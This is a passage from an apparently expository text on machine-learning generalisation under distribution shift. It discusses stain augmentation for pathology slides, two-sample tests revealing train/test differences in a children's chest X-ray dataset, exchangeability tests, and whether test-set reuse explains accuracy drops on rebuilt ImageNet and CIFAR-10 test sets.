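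Camelyon17-WILDS, a widely used benchmark, measures how much this matters. The task is to decide whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, with three used for training, one for validation and one for testing.

In the training data, stain colour happens to correlate with the presence of tumour. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) explains that more patches from the same three hospitals do not remove this correlation, because the hospitals still provide only three examples of how staining and other local conditions combine.

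They prove a version of this for linear regression with unlimited data from each of D hospitals. Let p be the number of features whose typical values differ between hospitals. Some of these features are useful and others, such as colour, are irrelevant. When D is smaller than p, the learned hypothesis has an avoidable risk at new hospitals at least (1 − D/p) times that of a hypothesis that ignores all p features. With three hospitals and 30 such features, the factor is 0.9, so the learned hypothesis gets at most a tenth of the benefit that the useful features could provide.

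Generic augmentations, such as flipping the image, do not lower this bound, because flipped images are equally common everywhere. Randomising everything that differs between hospitals also discards useful features. In Camelyon17, the hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, which affects how the tumours look. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend "targeted" augmentation, which randomises only the irrelevant differences. In their linear model, this makes the avoidable risk shrink roughly in proportion to (log D)/D as the number of hospitals, D, grows.

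For the slides, stain colour jitter, an existing technique, randomly alters an image's colour along the scales of the two stains and leaves the shapes of the cells alone. It raised accuracy at the unseen hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods tried. The opposite test could not be run on the slides, but it was run on photographs from wildlife cameras. Pasting animals onto random backgrounds raised the score for unseen cameras from 30.2% to 34.7%. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species, which roughly preserved the habitat, raised it to 36.5%.

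A validation set from the training hospitals could have led to the wrong choice about whether to use stain jitter. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a large network already trained on images and text from the internet. On held-out patches from the training hospitals, it was 99.5% accurate without stain jitter and 99.4% with it. At the unseen hospital, the figures were 96.0% and 97.1%. CLIP's earlier training had already removed most of the difference between hospitals, but the remaining benefit of augmentation appeared only at the unseen hospital.

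More recently, Hong (2026) tried to choose the size of the colour changes systematically in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, training networks from scratch five times for each method. Average accuracy at the test hospital was 63.9% without augmentation, 80.4% with mild stain jitter and 88.4% with strong jitter. It was 56.4% with a search for the most harmful changes in general properties, such as contrast and sharpness, and 93.9% with Hong's own method, which limits this search to the colour and concentration of the two stains.

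Hong set the limits of that search by measuring the variation in stain among 1,000 training images and allowing almost as much as the most extreme of them showed. An inequality similar to Hoeffding's then appears to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that each stain property of a new hospital will lie within the limits at least 95% of the time. However, the inequality assumes independent draws from the distribution of interest, and the images come from the training hospitals, not from a random sample of all hospitals. With n = 1,000 images, the bound on the error in the estimated shares is 0.047. With n = 3 hospitals, it is 0.85, which is too large to be useful.

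The measured improvement does not depend on this guarantee, but it has a similar weakness. Hong reports that results vary by ±1.6 points with the new method and ±11.3 without augmentation when the same network is retrained. These figures don't include variation between hospitals, which a benchmark with one test hospital cannot measure. Many teams have also developed methods while tracking their scores on that hospital.

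Pathology foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of slides and then used as a basis for many tasks, still have this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that they varied widely in how strongly the hospital of origin affected their output. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital from that output with 93–99% accuracy for nine of ten models. It also describes an evaluation of 20 models in which even combining colour standardisation with statistical correction did not eliminate the drops in performance between hospitals. Differences in surgical technique or tissue preparation may remain after the colours match. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) therefore fine-tunes ten such models and evaluates them on data from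 34 medical centres.

### When augmentation raises the risk

Stain jitter works because colour varies and is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Many common augmentations, such as rotating an object, also assume that the altered inputs are about as likely to occur as the originals. Lawrence and colleagues examined what happens when the change doesn't affect the label but the altered inputs are rare. For example, baseballs appear in photographs in every orientation, but coffee mugs mostly appear with the handle at the side.

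One analysis covers linear regression in which a transformation leaves d₀ of the d features unaltered and the label depends only on those d₀. Unlimited augmentation is then equivalent to discarding the altered features. With clearly fewer features than the n data points and no penalty on the weights, this always helps, even when the altered inputs never occur. The avoidable part of the risk falls from σ²d/(n − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1). For σ² = 4, 50 data points and ten features, five of them unaltered, it falls from 1.03 to 0.45.

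Augmentation can do harm when there are more features than data points, which is closer to the situation of large neural networks. Suppose a feature that the transformation scrambles is normally correlated with one that determines the label. Without augmentation, it provides a second measurement of the same quantity, but scrambling makes it useless. Lawrence and colleagues prove that augmentation increases the risk when such correlations are strong and there are few correlated pairs compared with data points.

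Augmentation can also raise the risk when the data are perfectly symmetric, meaning that altered and original inputs are equally likely. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and true weights whose squares sum to 1, the avoidable risk is approximately

1 − 1/γ + σ²/(γ − 1)

where γ > 1 is the number of usable features per data point. Take 100 data points, 200 features and σ² = 4. Without augmentation γ is 2, and the formula gives 4.5. If augmentation leaves 110 usable features, γ is 1.1 and the formula gives about 40. With 110 features for 100 points, the hypothesis can only just pass through every noisy label, and it needs extreme weights to do so. The 90 discarded features had been spreading the noise over many small weights. A penalty on large weights would limit the damage.

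Lawrence and colleagues tested these ideas on real data by training a classifier to distinguish original inputs from randomly rotated ones. An accuracy of 50% would mean the dataset has no preferred orientation. The classifier reached 87% for the handwritten digits, 94% for the shapes in ModelNet40 and 98% for QM9, a dataset of small molecules. All three have strongly preferred orientations, so one might expect augmentation by rotation to hurt performance on each.

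On unrotated test data, it lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 97.6% for the digits and from 78.1% to 62.0% for the shapes. But it helped or did no significant harm for most properties of the QM9 molecules. In QM7b, another molecular collection with a strongly preferred orientation, it nearly halved the error in predicting how electric charge is distributed.

One likely reason is that orientation helps to identify a shape but helps little in predicting a molecule's properties. A simple predictor that used only orientation identified 12.5% of the shapes correctly, but only 8.9% after random rotation. For the molecular properties, the corresponding advantage was only a few per cent. Another possible reason is that a molecule consists of small groups of atoms that occur in many orientations, even if the software that prepared the dataset aligned whole molecules. When Lawrence and colleagues cut the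 QM9 molecules into such groups, the classifier could tell rotated groups from original ones only 66% of the time. They consider this a plausible explanation for why augmentation helps, but have not shown that it is the cause.

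## Children's chest X-rays: testing whether two datasets share a distribution

The researchers who worked on tumour slides knew that their test images came from a different hospital. In many datasets nobody has recorded such differences, and an analyst has to look for them in the data. One example is a widely used collection of 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, which Daniel Kermany and colleagues released in 2018. The X-rays were taken at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, and physicians labelled them as normal or pneumonia. The usual version has 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) checked whether the training and test images share a distribution and found a clear difference, mostly among the healthy children.

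### What 16 images can show

If the images are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time will get all 16 validation images right with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Any model with a true accuracy above 83% has at least a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The validation folder is even less useful for choosing between models. If two models have accuracies of 95% and 90% and their mistakes are independent, the better one will score higher 57% of the time, tie 25% of the time and lose 18% of the time. The folder also has the wrong proportions, since half of its images show pneumonia, compared with 74% in the training folder and 62.5% in the test folder. According to *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026), the dataset's official training set has 5,232 images. That is exactly the 5,216 in the training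 folder plus the 16 in the validation folder, so somebody probably took the validation images out of the official training set later.

Most researchers therefore make their own validation set, and how they do it matters. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays*, left out the official test folder and split the 5,216 training images at random into new training, validation and test sets. The best model was a ResNet-50, a neural network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned on the X-rays. It misclassified three of the 523 test images and recognised 134 of the 135 normal ones.

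Vangala and colleagues also took their validation set from the training folder, but they kept all images of a patient on the same side of the split and tested on the official test folder. Their fine-tuned ResNet-50 recognised only 67% of the normal X-rays there. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the AUC was also lower, at 0.949 instead of 0.999, and a badly chosen decision threshold cannot fully explain the difference because the AUC does not depend on one. One possible explanation is that Roy Choudhury's random split put X-rays of the same child on both sides, which would be leakage. The other is that the test folder comes from a different distribution.

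### Guessing which folder an image came from

If two datasets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance at guessing which of them a new point belongs to. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) turns this into a statistical test. The analyst labels points from one dataset 0 and points from the other 1, mixes them, trains a classifier on part of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the datasets are equally large and share a distribution, each guess is correct with probability one half, so the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution.

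Vangala and colleagues passed every X-ray through a ResNet-50 without adapting it to X-rays. This turned each image into a list of about two thousand numbers that describe its shapes and textures. They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the image came from the test folder.

They used five-fold cross-validation to get out-of-fold predictions, meaning that each image's probability came from a regression fitted without that image. This was necessary because a regression with so many features would separate its own training images much better than chance even if someone had filled the two folders at random.

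Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because always guessing "training folder" is right 89% of the time. The AUC was 0.697, so in about 70% of pairs with one image from each folder, the test image got the higher predicted probability of coming from the test folder. When the team shuffled the folder labels as a control and repeated the whole procedure, the AUC was 0.503, which shows that the procedure does not find differences where there are none.

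In a second control, they compared their own training and validation sets, both taken from the training folder, and got 0.542. This is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but with this many independent images the standard error would be only about 0.011, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The split by patient may explain it. All of a child's X-rays are in the same set, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the child from one image can tell which set the others belong to, unless the folds also keep patients together. The same effect could have raised the 0.697, so 0.542 is a fairer benchmark for it than 0.5.

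The folders differed much more in their normal X-rays (AUC 0.898) than in their pneumonia X-rays (AUC 0.664). These differences within each class also rule out pure label shift, in which the test folder's smaller share of pneumonia cases would be the only difference. Under pure label shift, p(x|y) would be the same in both folders, so their normal images would be indistinguishable.

The team also reports each result as a proxy A-distance,

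d = 2(1 − 2ε)

where ε is the average of the partition classifier's error rates on the two datasets. The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. It was 1.226 for normal images, 0.395 for pneumonia and 0.117 for the second control, which correspond to error rates of 19%, 40% and 47%.

Duplicates do not explain the result, since copies of training images in the test folder would make the folders more alike. Vangala and colleagues also checked for them. They removed 32 exact copies, reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and computed the correlation between each test image and each training image. No pair reached 0.98, their threshold for a near-duplicate. Perceptual hashing, a common method for finding duplicate photographs, flagged about 93% of the test folder because all chest X-rays have much the same layout.

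*Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports that some patient numbers appear in both the training and test folders. If these are the same children, the overlap probably makes the official test somewhat too easy, so the true drop in performance would be larger than the measured one. The cause of the difference between the folders is unknown because the released data include no record of how the hospital took or selected the images.

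### A diagnosis from file properties

Vangala and colleagues also trained a set of decision trees to predict pneumonia from only the properties of each image file: its width and height, size in bytes, colour mode and JPEG compression settings. In cross-validation within the training folder, the classifier's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two classes, was 0.992. On the official test folder it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

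The normal and pneumonia images in the training folder must differ in how they were stored or processed. Colour mode is one property that varies, since *Comparative Analysis of Vision Transformers and Traditional Deep Learning Approaches* (2025) counted 251 colour files and 4,381 greyscale ones. An image classifier's input does not include file size, but it may contain traces of how the file was made. Roy Choudhury, for example, resized every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which distorts a wide image more than a nearly square one.

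Vangala and colleagues did not show that any network uses such traces. Their fine-tuned networks had AUCs between 0.893 and 0.974 on the official test folder, so they must have learned something that carries over from the training images to the test images.

When the folders differ, researchers usually pool all the images and split them again at random. Vangala and colleagues cite two studies that did this and reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%. Vangala and colleagues' own network with the highest AUC, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, had an accuracy of 85.8% on the official test folder.

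After pooling, each new part contains the same mixture of images, with about 89% from the old training and validation folders and 11% from the old test folder. A partition classifier would therefore find no difference between the parts, and the training, validation and test errors would look consistent. But every image keeps its file properties and its label when it moves, so the association between the two is as strong in the new test set as in the new training set. The file-only classifier would get roughly 94% of the new test set right even if it only guessed on the images from the old test folder.

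The error on the new test set is a good estimate of the risk for the pooled distribution. It provides little information about the error on X-rays from another hospital, where images of healthy and sick children are not stored in these particular ways. Before pooling, only the official test folder could be used to detect the shortcut.

Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, advises against pooling for the same reason. In Ng's example, the developers of a cat-recognition app have 10,000 pictures from its users and 200,000 from the internet. If they shuffled them all together, about 95% of the test set would be internet pictures, but the app has to handle users' pictures. Ng would validate and test only on users' pictures and train on the internet pictures plus the remaining users' pictures.

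Differences between hospitals can be even easier to detect than those between the folders. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of four large public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Three of the collections were from the United States and one was from Spain. They also trained seven types of network to diagnose diseases on each collection, and performance dropped substantially when the networks were tested on the other three. Possible shortcuts in such collections include text printed on the image and chest drains, since a drain shows that doctors have already found something wrong.

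### Thresholds and calibration chosen on validation data

A classifier gives each X-ray a probability of pneumonia, and X-rays above a chosen threshold count as positive. Vangala and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity on their validation set. Compared with the default threshold of 0.5, this raised balanced accuracy on the official test folder by an average of 0.090, to 0.787.

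The best threshold for the test folder would have raised the score by another 0.083, to 0.870, but finding it requires the test labels. Part of that gain is luck, because a threshold fitted to the test labels also fits their noise. The rest is further evidence against pure label shift. Sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold depend only on p(x|y), so if that had stayed the same, the best threshold on the validation set would also have been about the best on the test set.

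ViT-B/16 missed only 0.4% of the pneumonia cases but classified 37% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia. Normal X-rays were also the ones that differed most between the folders.

The team tried one correction that needs no test labels. They set the threshold so that the share of positive results matched an assumed share of pneumonia cases. This raised balanced accuracy to 0.863, closing 92% of the gap. The correction works only with a credible estimate of how common pneumonia is among the new patients, which a hospital may not have.

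Calibration transferred even less well. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the X-rays it gives an 80% probability of pneumonia do show pneumonia. Networks are often overconfident, and a common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With T = 1.41, the average value in this study, a probability of 95% becomes 89%, but the ranking of the images stays the same.

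Vangala and colleagues fitted T on the validation set. They then sorted the test predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The correction reduced this gap only from 0.172 to 0.169, and widened it in 9 of 26 training runs.

They conclude that such choices affect the reported score at least as much as the choice of network does. Their evidence is mixed. They report a spread in AUC of 0.026 among eight pre-trained networks, less than the average effect of 0.044 from fine-tuning a network instead of leaving most of it frozen. But the AUCs they list for the eight networks range from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081, which is larger than the fine-tuning effect. The evidence is better for the choice of threshold, which has an effect of 0.090 on balanced accuracy, compared with a spread of 0.060 among the networks.

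### A second validation set

When the training and validation data come from different distributions, a gap between E_t and E_v has two possible causes, as the lecture *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions* explains. The model has not seen the validation points before, and they are also a different kind of point. To separate the two causes, Ng holds out a random part of the training data as a second validation set, which he calls the "training dev set". It has the same distribution as the training set, but the model has not seen it.

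The error rates in this example are invented. Two models learn to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays, for use in another hospital:

| | Training images | Held-out images, same hospital | Images from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Model B | 2% | 13% | 14% |

Without the middle column, the two models look the same, with E_t = 2% and E_v = 14%. For model A, only one point of the 12-point gap comes from overfitting. The other 11 come from the change of hospital, so more X-rays from the first hospital would hardly help, but X-rays from the second probably would. For model B, 11 points come from overfitting, so the usual remedies are worth trying.

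The second validation set has to be free of leakage. If model B's developers split their images at random and the same children appear on both sides of the split, the middle figure might be 3% instead of 13%. They would then mistake overfitting for distribution shift and look for data from other hospitals.

A model's error may rise from one hospital to another because the new images are harder for anybody, rather than because the model has failed to adapt. In the lecture's speech recognition example, a model has an error of 10% on held-out general recordings and 6% on recordings made in cars, while people have errors of 4% and 6%. The car recordings are therefore harder for people, even though the model makes fewer errors on them, and the model already matches people there. In the invented example, it would help to know how often radiologists err on each hospital's images.

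Training on some of the new hospital's images and testing on others would also help, by showing what error is achievable there. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes the tumour slides, measures the effect of a shift by comparing performance on the new distribution with performance on a familiar one. It sets the familiar baseline case by case, because the data for the ideal comparison often did not exist.

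### Differences that tests detect and differences that do harm

A partition classifier is one of many two-sample tests, which check whether two datasets come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single feature. For every value, it compares the share of points below that value in each dataset, and its statistic is the largest difference. With K features, one can run K such tests and reject the hypothesis of a common distribution if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. Maximum mean discrepancy uses all the features together, comparing the similarity of points within each dataset with the similarity of points across the two.

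Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class. They then measured how often different tests noticed. The best method used a network already trained to classify the images. It applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the class probabilities that the network produced:

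| Number of new images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Partition classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The partition classifier does badly with few images, partly because it needs half of them for training. Its advantage is that it shows which images are most typical of the new dataset.

Rabanser and colleagues used this method to find a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets. Researchers have long treated the two sets as a random split, but the tests rejected that assumption. Many of the images that the partition classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the significance threshold of about 6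 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels.

In *Spectral smooth tests for goodness-of-fit*, Reis and Izbicki (2023) confirmed the difference with another test and found it for every digit except 4 and 5. Sevens with a bar through the stem, for example, are more typical of the training set.

These p-values assume independent images, but each MNIST writer contributed many digits. Even if two groups of writers came from the same population, their digits would differ more than two sets of independent digits would. The results therefore do not prove that the populations differ, though the images are not i.i.d. draws whether they do or not.

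The difference seems harmless. Rabanser and colleagues judged it so because the digit classifier accurately labelled the images that the partition classifier most confidently assigned to the new dataset. They found the same with photographs of objects taken from all sides. A test easily distinguished views between 0 and 175 degrees from those between 180 and 355 degrees, but a classifier trained on the first set was just as accurate on the second.

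With enough data, a test will detect differences that have no effect on the predictions, so a small p-value shows only that a difference exists. For the children's X-rays, the evidence of harm is the poor specificity and the thresholds that did not transfer; the partition classifier's AUC of 0.898 could not have shown harm on its own.

### What a test can miss

If a test finds no difference, there may still be one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the probability that a partition classifier detects a real difference at the 5% level:

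power ≈ Φ((a√n − 0.82)/√(1/4 − a²))

Here n is the number of held-out points, a is the classifier's true accuracy minus one half, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 55%, the probability is 26% with 100 held-out points and 94% with 1,000.

Small differences can matter yet be hard to detect. If 2% of the images in a new hospital come from an old scanner whose images the model always gets wrong, the error rate rises by about two percentage points. But even a perfect partition classifier could recognise only the images from that scanner and would have to guess on the rest, so its accuracy would be 51%. With 1,000 held-out points, it would detect the difference 16% of the time.

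If p(y|x) is the same in both datasets and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the two risks differ by at most 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy of the best possible partition classifier on equally large datasets. In the scanner example, this bound is exactly two percentage points. In practice A is unknown, and the accuracy of a logistic regression on the output of a ResNet-50 is not a safe substitute, because the regression may miss differences that a better classifier would find.

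The condition on p(y|x) is the more serious restriction, because tests on the inputs alone cannot detect concept shift, however large the sample. Suppose the physicians change their criteria, and 5% of all X-rays move from the normal class to the pneumonia class. The images do not change, so a partition classifier can do no better than chance, but the model's error rate may rise by up to five percentage points.

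Ng gives an example with house prices. A house in New York costs far more than one of the same size in Detroit. If size is the only feature and both cities have the same mix of sizes, a test on the features will find no difference between the two cities.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a test that can detect such a shift, because the partition classifier is given the labels of both datasets as well as the features. The classifier could also distinguish the datasets by their features alone, so the test reweights the points of one dataset to match the feature distribution of the other. After reweighting, the expected accuracy is exactly one half if p(y|x) is the same in both datasets. As with the reweighted validation errors for maps, the two datasets must overlap and the weights must be accurate.

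### Tests that read the data in order

Two-sample tests require the analyst to decide in advance which points to compare. If the data arrive one after another, there may be no natural place to divide them, and repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level will give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests of exchangeability avoid both problems. They check whether the order of the points carries information, since the order of i.i.d. points carries none.

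*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes such a test as a game of chance. For each new point, the method measures how unusual it is compared with earlier points, for example by how far a model's prediction was from the label. The p-value is roughly the share of points at least as unusual as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

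An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this. In the simplest version, each p-value multiplies the capital by

1 + b(2p − 1)

where the gambler chooses b before seeing p. The average of this factor over evenly spread p-values is 1, so the game is fair. If the gambler expects unusual points and chooses b = −0.5, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and fourteen such values in a row bring it above 100. A theorem by Jean Ville states that in a fair game of this kind, the probability of ever reaching a capital of C is at most 1/C. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the test runs.

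Hallberg Szabadváry tried this on a dataset of 1,599 red and 4,898 white wines with quality scores. In the original order, with all the red wines first, the capital grew to at least 10¹⁵ with each of the seven main versions of the method, and to about 10⁸⁹ with the best. After shuffling, it shrank to almost nothing with all seven.

In another experiment, a model learned to predict the quality of white wines and was then given only red ones. Its average error rose from 0.49 to 0.81 points, and the simple version of the test typically raised an alarm after 86 red wines. This test uses prediction errors, so it could also have detected a concept shift, but it needs each new point's label soon after the prediction.

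Shuffling a dataset before testing it for exchangeability makes the test useless. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that a random reordering guarantees exchangeability but not the i.i.d. assumption. Anyone who has counted all 1,599 red wines in the shuffled file knows that the rest are white, so the wines are not independent, even though their order carries no information. Similarly, a pooled and reshuffled file of the children's X-rays would pass any test of exchangeability but still contain the file-property shortcut.

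## ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rebuilt: lower accuracy on new test images

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that matched the originals. They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images. Every model was less accurate on the new test images than on the original ones.

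### Repeating the original procedures

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they mostly reported accuracy on the validation set, so it served as a test set.

For CIFAR-10, the team took new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection the originals came from, and matched the original keywords within each class. Students had labelled the original images, so two graduate students on the team labelled the 2,000 new ones.

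For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period to the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the pictures that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A clear photograph of a goldfish has a higher selection frequency than a confusing one. The workers also judged some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could sample ten new pictures per class with about the same selection frequencies as the originals.

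Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's first five guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The order of the models hardly changed. The best of the CIFAR-10 models stayed first, and the oldest method stayed last.

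### A worn-out test set or harder images

Write E_old and E_new for a model's error on the two test sets, and R_old and R_new for its risk on the distributions behind them. The increase in error has three parts:

E_new − E_old = (R_old − E_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (E_new − R_new)

The first part is large if researchers have picked models that happen to suit the old test images, which makes E_old too low. The middle part is the effect of a distribution shift introduced by rebuilding the test set. The last part is the new test set's sampling error. Because the models are independent of the new images, this error is at most about one percentage point for ImageNet's 10,000 images.

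We cannot tell from a single model's scores how much of the drop comes from tuning on the old test set and how much from a shift in the image distribution, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had inflated the old scores, later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy is roughly 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it is roughly 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points. Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old images corresponds to more than a point on the new ones.

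It is tempting to conclude that better models are also more robust, but the slope may only reflect the percentage scale. A model with 98% accuracy has few easy images left to lose. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill s. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), then the accuracy is Φ(z) with

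z = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

Here Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is known as the probit of the accuracy. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and equally varied, every classifier's z falls by the same amount. The published CIFAR-10 accuracies fit this closely:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
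| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The drop in percentage points varies by a factor of four, but the drop in z is almost constant. So a uniform increase in difficulty alone would produce the slope of 1.69, without any gain in robustness.

This is still evidence against overfitting through reuse of the test set, because the newest models did not lose more than the older ones on either scale. It does not rule out a milder effect, in which reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues concede that this would produce much the same pattern.

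### How choosing by score creates dependence

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that once test scores influence the choice of the next model, that model is no longer independent of the test points.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 100 classifiers answer them by tossing coins. Each has a true accuracy of 50%. The best of them will typically score about 54%. That is about 4 points above its true accuracy, which is within the 6.4-point margin given by the bound for M fixed candidates when M = 100.

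Now suppose the analyst reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, so that all 100 score at least 50% on this test set, with an average of about 51.3%. The analyst then takes their majority answer to each question. Each vote is right slightly more often than not, and the votes are independent, so the small advantages add up. The majority will be right on about Φ(2 × 0.0126 × √100), or 60%, of the test questions, but still on only half of new questions.

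The vote exceeds the margin for 100 candidates because the analyst constructed it from the test results, so it was not a candidate beforehand. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) similarly distinguishes evaluating many finished models at once, which does little harm with 10,000 test points, from designing each model after seeing the previous models' scores.

### How much reuse has inflated scores

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner check for the effects of test-set reuse than a rebuilt test set does. Kaggle splits each contest's test data into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. If the split is random, both parts have the same distribution, so a gap between the scores points to chance or reuse of the public part.

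Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Public and private scores were nearly equal in 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. The exception was a robot surface-detection task, whose organisers confirmed that the split was not i.i.d.

Roelofs and colleagues found somewhat larger gaps among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt. In a contest about insurance purchases with 24,532 submissions, the leaders' public scores were about one point too high. They also calculated how often randomly dividing a submission's mistakes would produce a gap that large. In the four most popular contests, improbable gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. This pattern is consistent with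 slight adaptation, although with test sets this large, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance.

Several of the outliers had small test sets, though this wasn't always obvious from the number of examples. One contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people, so the effective sample size may have been far smaller.

Kaggle contestants have a reason not to chase the public score, because they know that hidden data will decide the prize. Researchers who publish benchmark results usually face no such check. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, therefore measured the effect of using the test set to tune hyperparameters, the settings that fitting does not determine, such as the learning rate. In each run they drew new training, validation and test sets and trained 30 randomly chosen configurations.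 They then selected the configuration with the best test score and the one with the best validation score, and compared the test accuracy of the two. They did 30 runs for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

On CIFAR-10, choosing configurations by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. When the team scored the same configurations on the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, the advantage was indistinguishable from noise, as expected if it came only from selection. On RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples in total, choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

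On three benchmarks, the models ranked in the same order whether the team tuned them all on the test set or all on validation data. On the other two, a single pair of nearly equal models changed places. But tuning only one model on the test set changed its rank in 18 of 40 cases.

Thirty random configurations are a mild test of reuse, because no configuration depends on the score of an earlier one. Over a decade of research, there are more chances to build models using earlier scores, as in the voting example. Still, reuse would have to inflate scores many times more than it did here to explain drops of 3 to 15 points. Results for ordinary validation sets are similarly reassuring. Overtuning occurs when a search moves to settings that look better on the validation data but do worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports none in about 60% of the tuning runs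 it analyses.

One likely reason for the small effect is that successful models resemble each other. Recht and colleagues noticed that the networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of 10,000 images. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one model would be right on 9.5% of the images, and the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.31 points from chance alone. If exactly one is right on only 2% of the images, the standard deviation is 0.14 points. Chance then affects the ranking less, so the highest score is less inflated by luck.

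Another possible explanation is that researchers mostly build on a model when it clearly beats the record, so small fluctuations in test scores have little influence on later work. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

### A holdout set that can survive reuse

An organiser can enforce such restraint by limiting what analysts learn about the held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a method for this, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst has the training set but can consult the holdout set only through Thresholdout.

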